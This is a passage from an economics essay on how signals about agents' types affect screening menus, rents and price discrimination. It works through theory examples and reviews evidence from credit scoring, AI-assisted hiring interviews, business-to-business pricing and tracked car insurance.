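In the pool with 80% low-cost suppliers, a better signal at first raises the average rent. Without a label, the odds that a supplier has a low cost are 4 to 1, so the buyer offers only one contract, 8 units for a payment of 16. High-cost suppliers sell nothing, and low-cost suppliers earn no rent. With a 75% accurate label, a "high cost" label cuts the odds to 4 to 3, and the buyer adds a contract for 3.33 units. High-cost suppliers with that label can now trade, and low-cost suppliers with that label earn a rent of 6.67. The latter are a fifth of the pool, so the average rent rises from 0 to 1.33. The buyer's average payoff also rises, from 25.6 to 26.4.

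Whether the rent rises or falls depends on how it varies with the buyer's belief. If the buyer thinks that the supplier has low costs with probability ν, the expected rent is

2ν × (6 − 2ν/(1 − ν))

as long as ν is below 0.75, and zero above that. The curve climbs from zero to a peak of 4 at ν = ½, falls back to zero at ν = 0.75, and stays there. A signal replaces the prior with posteriors that average to it. If the curve is concave (bends downwards) over the range of those posteriors, the average rent falls, and if it is convex (bends upwards), the average rent rises.

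This curve is concave below 0.75 and bends upward only at 0.75, where the buyer stops dealing with high-cost suppliers. An even prior is at the peak, so any signal that moves the buyer's belief must lower the rent. At a prior of 0.8 the curve is flat at zero, so a signal can only raise the rent.

The same test applies to total surplus, whose curve is also concave below 0.75 and bends upwards at that point. Labels with an accuracy of 0.6 move an even prior to 0.4 or 0.6, inside the concave range, so total surplus falls. Labels with an accuracy of 0.9 move it to 0.1 or 0.9, on opposite sides of the bend, and total surplus rises. The buyer's own earnings are a convex function of its belief, so it never loses from a free signal.

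### The limits of price discrimination

A label is one of many ways to divide a pool of agents into groups, and a different grouping could change how the surplus is shared. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) works out every possible way the surplus can be shared when a seller charges each group of customers its own price, a practice called third-degree price discrimination.

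Suppose 18 customers each want one unit of a good that costs nothing to supply. Six value it at 1, six at 2 and six at 3. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, its best price is 2, which earns 24. The customers who value the good at 3 each get a surplus of 1, for a total of 6, and those who value it at 1 don't buy. Now suppose the customers are divided into three segments.

| Segment | Customers with value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Revenue at a price of 1 | At 2 | At 3 |
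|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

In segments A and B, several prices are equally profitable for the seller. If it charges 1 in A and 2 in the others, it earns 24, everybody buys, and the customers keep 12, twice as much as before. If it charges 3 in A and B and 2 in C, it still earns 24, but the customers keep nothing and nine of them don't buy. The same segments can therefore lead to the best or the worst outcome for customers, depending on which of these prices the seller chooses.

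Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved that some segmentation reaches every division of the surplus that respects three limits:

- Customers as a group cannot end up below zero, because nobody has to buy.
- The seller cannot earn less than it would from the best single price, because it could charge that price in every segment.
- The two together cannot get more than the surplus from serving everyone who values the good above its cost.

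These limits enclose a triangle on a graph with the customers' surplus on one axis and the seller's profit on the other. In the example, its corners are (12, 24), (0, 24) and (0, 36), with the customers' surplus given first. The last corner is the outcome of perfect price discrimination, in which the seller knows every customer's value.

One supporting claim in the 2015 article was that any segmentation in which the seller randomises between prices has an equivalent with one segment per price. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, disproves this with a counterexample that has two customer values, 1 and 2, each held by half of the market. The seller does equally well at either price and tosses a coin. An equivalent without the coin would need two segments with different prices but the same mix of customers, and the original definition treats segments with the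 same mix as one. Kuwahara repairs the claim by identifying each segment by both its mix and its price.

The triangle result still holds. Even under the original definition, setting one fixed price in each segment can achieve every point in the triangle, unless the seller would earn the same profit without segmentation by charging any of the customers' values. In that case, only part of the edge where the seller's profit is lowest is out of reach.

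The theorem covers any information the seller could be given, whereas a seller that chooses its own information aims for profit. Tekdir shows that, with two customer values, every point inside the triangle can result from the seller's own choice for some cost of information, so cost alone does not rule out a good result for customers. In the market described earlier, where 60% of customers value the product at $2 and the rest at $1, customers could in principle keep $0.40 each on average. But when information is priced by entropy, the seller's best choice never leaves them more than about $0.08, whatever the information costs. The seller collects data to charge $2 to those who would pay it, so customers gain only when it mistakenly charges one of them $1.

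### Menus within each segment

A principal that offers a menu in each segment can also vary the quantity or quality, so signals cannot reach every point in the triangle. In the even supplier pool, the buyer earns 20 without a signal and the first-best total is 25, so the triangle would allow suppliers a rent of 5. Their rent is at most 4 under any signal, which is the peak of the rent curve. The buyer orders less than the efficient quantity from high-cost suppliers in every segment with both types and pays no rent in a segment with one type, so suppliers cannot earn rent without some loss of trade.

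Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2026), in *Screening and Segmenting*, find the segmentation that is best for customers when the seller screens within every segment. Their method counts the rent at its source. High-cost suppliers earn no rent, but their contract is what makes pretending worthwhile, so each of them generates a rent for the low-cost suppliers in the same segment. In the example, this rent is

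odds of low cost × 2 × high-cost quantity = (6 − q) × q

because q = 6 − 2 × odds. It is largest at q = 3, half of the efficient quantity, where the odds are 1.5 and low-cost suppliers make up 60% of the segment. If they are more than 60% of the pool, suppliers gain when a signal removes some low-cost suppliers from the segment that contains the high-cost ones. If they are 60% or less, every signal leaves the average rent unchanged or lower.

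When 80% of the pool is low-cost, the best signal for suppliers identifies 50 of the 80 low-cost suppliers in every 100 and leaves the other 30 grouped with the 20 high-cost ones. Suppliers then earn an average rent of 1.8 and the buyer earns 26.5, for a total of 28.3, all higher than with the 75% accurate label. The maximum average rent in the triangle is 3.6, so screening halves the most that suppliers can get from a signal.

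When customer values are continuous, the segmentation that is best for customers gives those with the same value the same quality in every segment, and only the price varies. Under regularity conditions on demand and cost, the seller can use the same price list in every segment and add a fixed fee that varies by segment. A customer pays less in a segment that includes people with lower values, because the seller has to keep the fee low enough for those people to buy.

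The same conditions give a simple test of whether any segmentation can help customers, based on how many higher-value customers there are for each customer at the lowest value. If there are few, the seller already serves low-value customers well, and dividing the market only reduces customers' rents. Suppose the cost of quality is quadratic and customers' values are spread evenly between the lowest value and 90. If the lowest value is 60 or more, no segmentation makes customers better off. If it is 40, some segmentation does. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang conclude that a blanket ban on segmentation could hurt customers in some markets, while in others no segmentation can benefit them.

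Their conclusion, like the triangle, takes the mix of customers as given, but the mix can change, for example when a platform decides whom to admit. The mix itself then limits rents. Kyriazis (2026), in *Designing Markets for Screening*, asks which mix gives agents the most. The best mix for agents includes a range of types who all trade and choose different contracts, plus a sizeable group of the highest type. Profit and total surplus are both highest when all agents are of the highest type, and the principal then takes all the surplus. If an institution can choose the mix freely, segmentation does not raise the maximum agents can get at any given level of profit. In the supplier example, the best pool for suppliers is half low-cost and half high-cost, and no division of any pool yields an average rent above 4.

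A similar limit holds for a seller who posts prices. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, assumes that a regulator knows only the range of possible customer values. If the highest value is 100, average customer surplus can never exceed about 37. Customers can get that much without any segmentation if the seller earns the same at every price from 37 to 100 and so has no reason to prefer a high one. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best segmentation gives customers an average surplus of 25. A different distribution of values within the same range would give them 35 with the same profit for the seller.

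### When the principal knows what the agent does not

These results all assume that the agent knows its own type at least as well as the principal does. In the insurance model of Brunnermeier and colleagues, by contrast, the customer knows their lifestyle, but only the insurer knows, from its data, how lifestyle relates to risk.

Suppose, as before, that full insurance creates a surplus of 5 per customer and the two lifestyles are equally common. The insurer's data show whether an indulgent lifestyle raises or lowers the expected loss by 2, and customers think both are equally likely.

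- If the insurer reveals the answer, it has to screen. It gives the low-risk lifestyle 80% coverage, earns 4.1, and leaves customers an average rent of 0.8. The total is 4.9.
- If it stays silent, both groups expect the same loss and buy the same full coverage. The insurer earns 5 and customers get nothing.

Silence makes the customers' private information worthless. It also raises total surplus, because nobody is underinsured.

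Silence does not always work as well for the insurer. If customers think it three times as likely as not that indulgence raises the loss, silence leaves them expecting a difference of 1, and the insurer earns about 4.53. It does slightly better by staying silent half of the time, with the two answers equally likely when it does, and revealing the truth otherwise. It then earns 5 when silent and 4.1 when it reveals the truth, or 4.55 on average. This requires the insurer to commit in advance to when it will speak.

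Customers who do not infer anything from the insurer's offers can do worse. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider gullible customers, who believe whatever correlation the insurer reports. The insurer reports the opposite of the truth and sells generous coverage at a high price to people whose risk is low. It earns more than the benchmark insurer whatever the true correlation is. If customers instead keep their prior, the insurer gains on average, but their mistaken belief hurts it for some correlations.

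Brunnermeier and colleagues also compare two remedies. Competition from insurers without the data raises both customer surplus and total surplus. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistics also helps customers but lowers total surplus, because the insurer returns to screening with partial coverage. In the example with equally likely answers, publication gives customers 0.8 and costs the insurer 0.9.

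## Evidence from lending, insurance, pricing and hiring

The theory does not settle how precise machine-made signals of type are, or whether firms that have them stop offering menus. Most of the detailed evidence on these questions concerns credit scores and other statistical models that companies used before generative AI. The evidence on language models is newer and comes mainly from hiring.

### A score that sorts borrowers roughly

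In June 2001, a US company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records introduced an automated credit score. Fewer than 40% of its customers repaid in full. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) compares the company's loans from 2000 with those from the year after the change. In that later year, 50.3% of the third of borrowers with the lowest predicted risk repaid in full, against 30.5% of the third with the highest.

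The score still raised profit by about $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000. Before the company adopted it, every buyer had to put down at least $600. Afterwards the company asked for as much as $1,500 from the riskiest applicants, and the share of high-risk applicants who bought a car fell by more than half. The default rate among high-risk buyers fell from 70% to 62%. Low-risk applicants faced roughly the same minimum as before, but the company let them finance more expensive cars.

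This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes between the two years may have contributed. Controlling for local unemployment and house prices raised the estimated gain for both low-risk and high-risk buyers.

### Errors that a better algorithm does not remove

Better prediction methods have replaced the scores of 2001, but they help more with some borrowers than with others. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit records of 50 million US consumers to data on homes and mortgage lenders, and checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants.

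Because rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, Blattner and Nelson checked whether all applicants, accepted or not, fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as a credit card or car loan, in the next two years. They measured the score's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect score. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

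In one model of mortgage lending, the noise in the credit score has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Suppose that true risk has the same variance in both groups, and that the noise for non-minority applicants has that variance too. If risk and noise are normally distributed, the lender should give the score a weight of 0.5 for non-minority applicants and 0.17 for minority applicants. The score then removes half of the lender's uncertainty about a non-minority applicant's risk, measured by variance, but only about a sixth for a minority applicant.

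Blattner and Nelson also tested whether machine learning would close the gap. They trained several kinds of model on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Fitting a separate model for each group made little difference, and neither did giving the smaller group more weight in training. About half of the gap came from the contents of the credit files, such as few loans, a short history or a past default. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut the differences in approval rates by about half.

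In Blattner and Nelson's data, most of the prediction error comes from information missing from the credit file, so a better algorithm using the same file would still be imprecise. This is evidence against the view that precise signals will replace screening. A system with access to other records, such as bank transactions, might do better, but Blattner and Nelson did not test one.

### What an AI interview reveals

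Language models can collect new information as well as analyse existing records. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI system that interviews job candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and rates their skills. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which developed the system.

One study covered 4,372 past candidates for 183 roles who had completed both an AI interview and a final interview with a person. A model trained on half of the candidates predicted which of the other half had passed the final interview. Adding the AI's report to the usual data on candidates and roles raised the model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest.

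An AUC can be converted into the accuracy of a two-valued label if the scores of both types are normally distributed with the same spread and the types are equally common. A correlation between prediction and truth can similarly be converted into the chance of correctly placing a person above or below the average. The table does this for the AI interviews and for the "digital twins", the language models that imitated survey respondents.

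| Signal | What it predicts | Reported measure | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data, junior candidates | Passing the final interview | AUC 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Usual data plus AI interview, junior candidates | Passing the final interview | AUC 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Usual data, other candidates | Passing the final interview | AUC 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Usual data plus AI interview, other candidates | Passing the final interview | AUC 0.86 | 0.78 |
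| Digital twins, entirely new studies | A person's survey answers | Correlation 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Digital twins, best set-up on a household survey | A person's survey answers | Correlation 0.59 | 0.70 |

In the supplier example, a buyer using the best menus earns about 21.0 with labels of accuracy 0.72 and about 21.8 with labels of accuracy 0.78. It would earn 20 without a label and 25 if it knew every type. Zhang and Zhang's simulation assumed an accuracy of about 0.8, slightly above 0.78. None of the signals is close to 0.99, the accuracy at which a buyer loses almost nothing by trusting its label.

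In the interview study, an independent expert listened to 60 recorded interviews and agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill. This figure measures whether the AI assesses an interview as an expert would, though a vendor could present it as 96% accuracy. The AUC measures how much the interview reveals about a later result. An employer choosing whom to hire needs the AUC, ideally for job performance, which Aka and colleagues could not observe.

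They also ran two experiments with real vacancies. In one, recruiters chose a shortlist from 1,108 candidates who had all taken the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports. Of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the reports, 46% passed a final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted by the other recruiters. The hiring managers did not know which recruiters had seen a report. The standard error of the difference is 8.5 percentage points, so the true gain could be between almost nothing and about 34 points. In the other experiment, with 34,493 applicants, the AI interview was part of the normal hiring process. The gain was 20 points, with a standard error of 11.8.

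### More offers and better retention

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications. The experiment randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. The comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 applicants, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment.

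Among applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

A more precise signal could produce this result, because it spreads the estimates more widely and so puts more applicants above a high bar. If the estimates are normally distributed and the bar stays the same, a modest gain in precision that widened the spread by about 5% would explain the whole increase in offers.

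Some other findings fit this explanation poorly. A wider spread should produce more high scores and more low ones, but recruiters gave AI-interviewed applicants fewer low scores, more medium ones and the same share of high ones. When the AI had conducted the interview, recruiters also gave the interview score less weight and the language test more. An employer that thought the interview had become more precise would do the opposite.

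Simple leniency does not explain the results either, because lower standards should produce worse hires. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. They attribute the gains to consistency, since human recruiters each interview in their own way, which adds noise. Jabarian calls the pattern "improved signal extraction" in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, but the experiment did not directly measure how precise either kind of interview was.

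### Borrowers still choose within a risk grade

The car lender kept a form of menu after it introduced the score. The score set the minimum down payment, and a buyer could put down more and borrow less. *Contract Pricing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2010) studies that choice using more than 50,000 applications to the same company from June 2001 to December 2004.

About 43% of buyers made exactly the minimum down payment. Of these, 67% defaulted, against 56% of those who paid more. The difference remained after controlling for characteristics of the buyer and the car, so the choice of down payment gave the lender information about default risk that was missing from the score.

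A buyer who puts down $500 more than an otherwise identical buyer makes an estimated 21.6% more of the payments. Of this, 19.3 points arise because the smaller loan is easier to repay, and 2.3 because people who choose to put down more are better risks. The minimum down payment screened more strongly. Buyers who would have walked away if the minimum had been slightly higher had a 66% chance of default, compared with 59% for the average buyer.

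Einav and colleagues also estimated what the score was worth to a lender that sets its down payments as profitably as possible:

| What the lender knows | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|
| Nothing about individual applicants | $299 |
| The credit grade | $366 |
| Everything the applicant knows when buying | about $586 |

The score closed 23% of the gap between no information and full information, the same share that a label with an accuracy of about 0.74 closes in the supplier example. The lending figures are over twenty years old, and a modern score would probably do better. They still support the claim that incentive constraints remain when the signal is noisy, since applicants kept much of their private information and it affected which terms they chose. They are weaker evidence that the lender needed a menu, because a lender has little reason to turn away a buyer who offers more cash.

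### Personal prices and volume discounts

Sellers can also use data to divide customers into groups, with or without a menu in each group. *An Empirical Analysis of Optimal Nonlinear Pricing in Business-to-Business Markets* (Ghili and Yoon, 2024) did this for LifeLabs Learning, a New York company that sells training workshops to employers. LifeLabs charges less per workshop as the client buys more, so its price list is a menu.

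Ghili and Yoon's data cover 2020 and 2021 and include deals that fell through, along with the number of workshops the client wanted. If large deals fail more often than small ones, large clients are probably more sensitive to price. Ghili and Yoon used the relationship between deal size and failure to estimate how much each kind of client would pay, then simulated the company's annual profit under different pricing schemes.

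| Pricing method | Annual profit |
|---|---|
| One price per workshop | $16.2 million |
| One menu, with five prices that depend on quantity | $17.5 million |
| The same kind of menu plus a fixed fee | $18.1 million |
| Seven groups of clients, each with its own menu | $19.0 million |
| Every client pays exactly what the workshops are worth to it | $34.9 million |

Dividing the clients into seven groups raised profit by 8.1% over a single menu. That closes only 8% of the gap between the single menu's profit and the profit in the last row, about as much as a label with an accuracy of 0.65 does in the supplier example. The groups depended on an estimate of each client's willingness to pay, which many seemingly relevant facts, such as the client's industry, hardly predicted.

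In other settings, customer data can be far more informative. Ghili and Yoon contrast their result with a 2017 study by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, which led the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to change its prices. In that study, setting prices for sufficiently narrow groups of customers earned almost as much as knowing what each customer would pay. This is the strongest field evidence that precise signals can replace screening. But customers in the study only decided whether to buy, not how much, so it could not compare personal prices with a menu of quantities.

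The workshop study measures what a seller loses by ignoring the incentive constraints. Ghili and Yoon set the best price for each size of client separately, as if a client could not change its order to get a cheaper rate. When they then let clients choose freely, profit fell by less than 0.1%, because the separate prices were already close to those in the best menu.

A repeat of the exercise used altered data in which medium-sized clients were much keener to buy than the others, or much less keen. Ignoring the constraints cost 8 to 9% of profit, because clients changed the size of their orders to get cheaper prices. The best menu avoided this with prices that varied less between sizes. The cost of ignoring the constraints therefore depends on how much the contracts differ, as well as on the precision of the signal.

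All of these profits come from an estimated model, and no client faced the seven menus. The model also assumes that every client that contacted the company would have accepted free workshops. The company told Ghili and Yoon that clients often hear what other clients paid, which makes it harder to charge each one a different price.

### Drivers who agree to be tracked

Car insurance comes closest to the third view, in which a weak signal is enough if payment can depend on it later. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large US insurer that offered customers a tracking device. Drivers who accepted could earn a discount on future premiums, depending on how they drove while the device was recording, so they chose a contract before the signal arrived.

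*Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes a study of more than one million customers from 2012 to 2016. It reports that drivers who accepted tracking were less risky even after the tracking ended, and that their scores strongly predicted later claims. The insurer thus learned from both the driver's choice and the score. It kept a menu of two contracts and made tracking part of one of them.

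The programme still extracted far less rent than the full extraction in the theory. That result relies on large penalties, which the insurer cannot impose because a driver with a bad score can move to a rival that does not see the score. Drivers also dislike being tracked, so the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade them to join. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid being tracked.

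Drivers made 30% fewer claims while the device was recording than afterwards, so a good score partly reflects temporary care as well as the driver's type. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme produced a total gain of about $13 per driver per year. About two thirds came from safer driving, and the rest, roughly $4, came from premiums that matched each driver's risk more closely.

### Choices that reveal type in hiring

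Applicants' choices gave employers information in the AI interview studies, even though the employers did not offer menus of wages. In the part of Jabarian and Henkel's experiment where applicants could pick their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and they scored lower on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a person. An employer could use that choice as evidence of ability, but weaker applicants would then have a reason to stop choosing the AI.

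Applicants also choose whether to complete an interview, and only about a quarter of those Aka and colleagues invited did. Five months later, 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had never completed it. This suggests that people who are searching harder for work are more willing to spend the time, so the requirement screens applicants before the AI scores anyone.

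AI screening can also drive away well-qualified applicants. Aka and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Avery and others with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would score cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and the loss was greatest among the best qualified and among women. Screening that requires agents to give up time or privacy must satisfy its own participation constraint. If the best applicants refuse, the employer may be worse off even with precise scores for the others.

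### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a menu with a single offer per label at several levels of precision, and neither did Zhang and Zhang's simulation. They also don't measure how well a language model estimates a borrower's risk or a customer's willingness to pay. The car insurer made later prices depend on a score, but no study tests an enforceable contract with a bet large enough to remove the agent's rent.

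A direct test would have to be large because the expected difference is small. In the supplier example with a label accuracy of 0.78, the best menus earn 0.28 more per supplier than a single offer made as if the label were correct. The buyer's earnings per supplier range from 0 to 32, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a trial would need about 20,000 suppliers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Few buyers of machined parts deal with that many suppliers, but a large lender, insurer or online marketplace could run such a trial. At an accuracy of 0.99, the difference shrinks to 0.01 and each group would need about 8 million suppliers.
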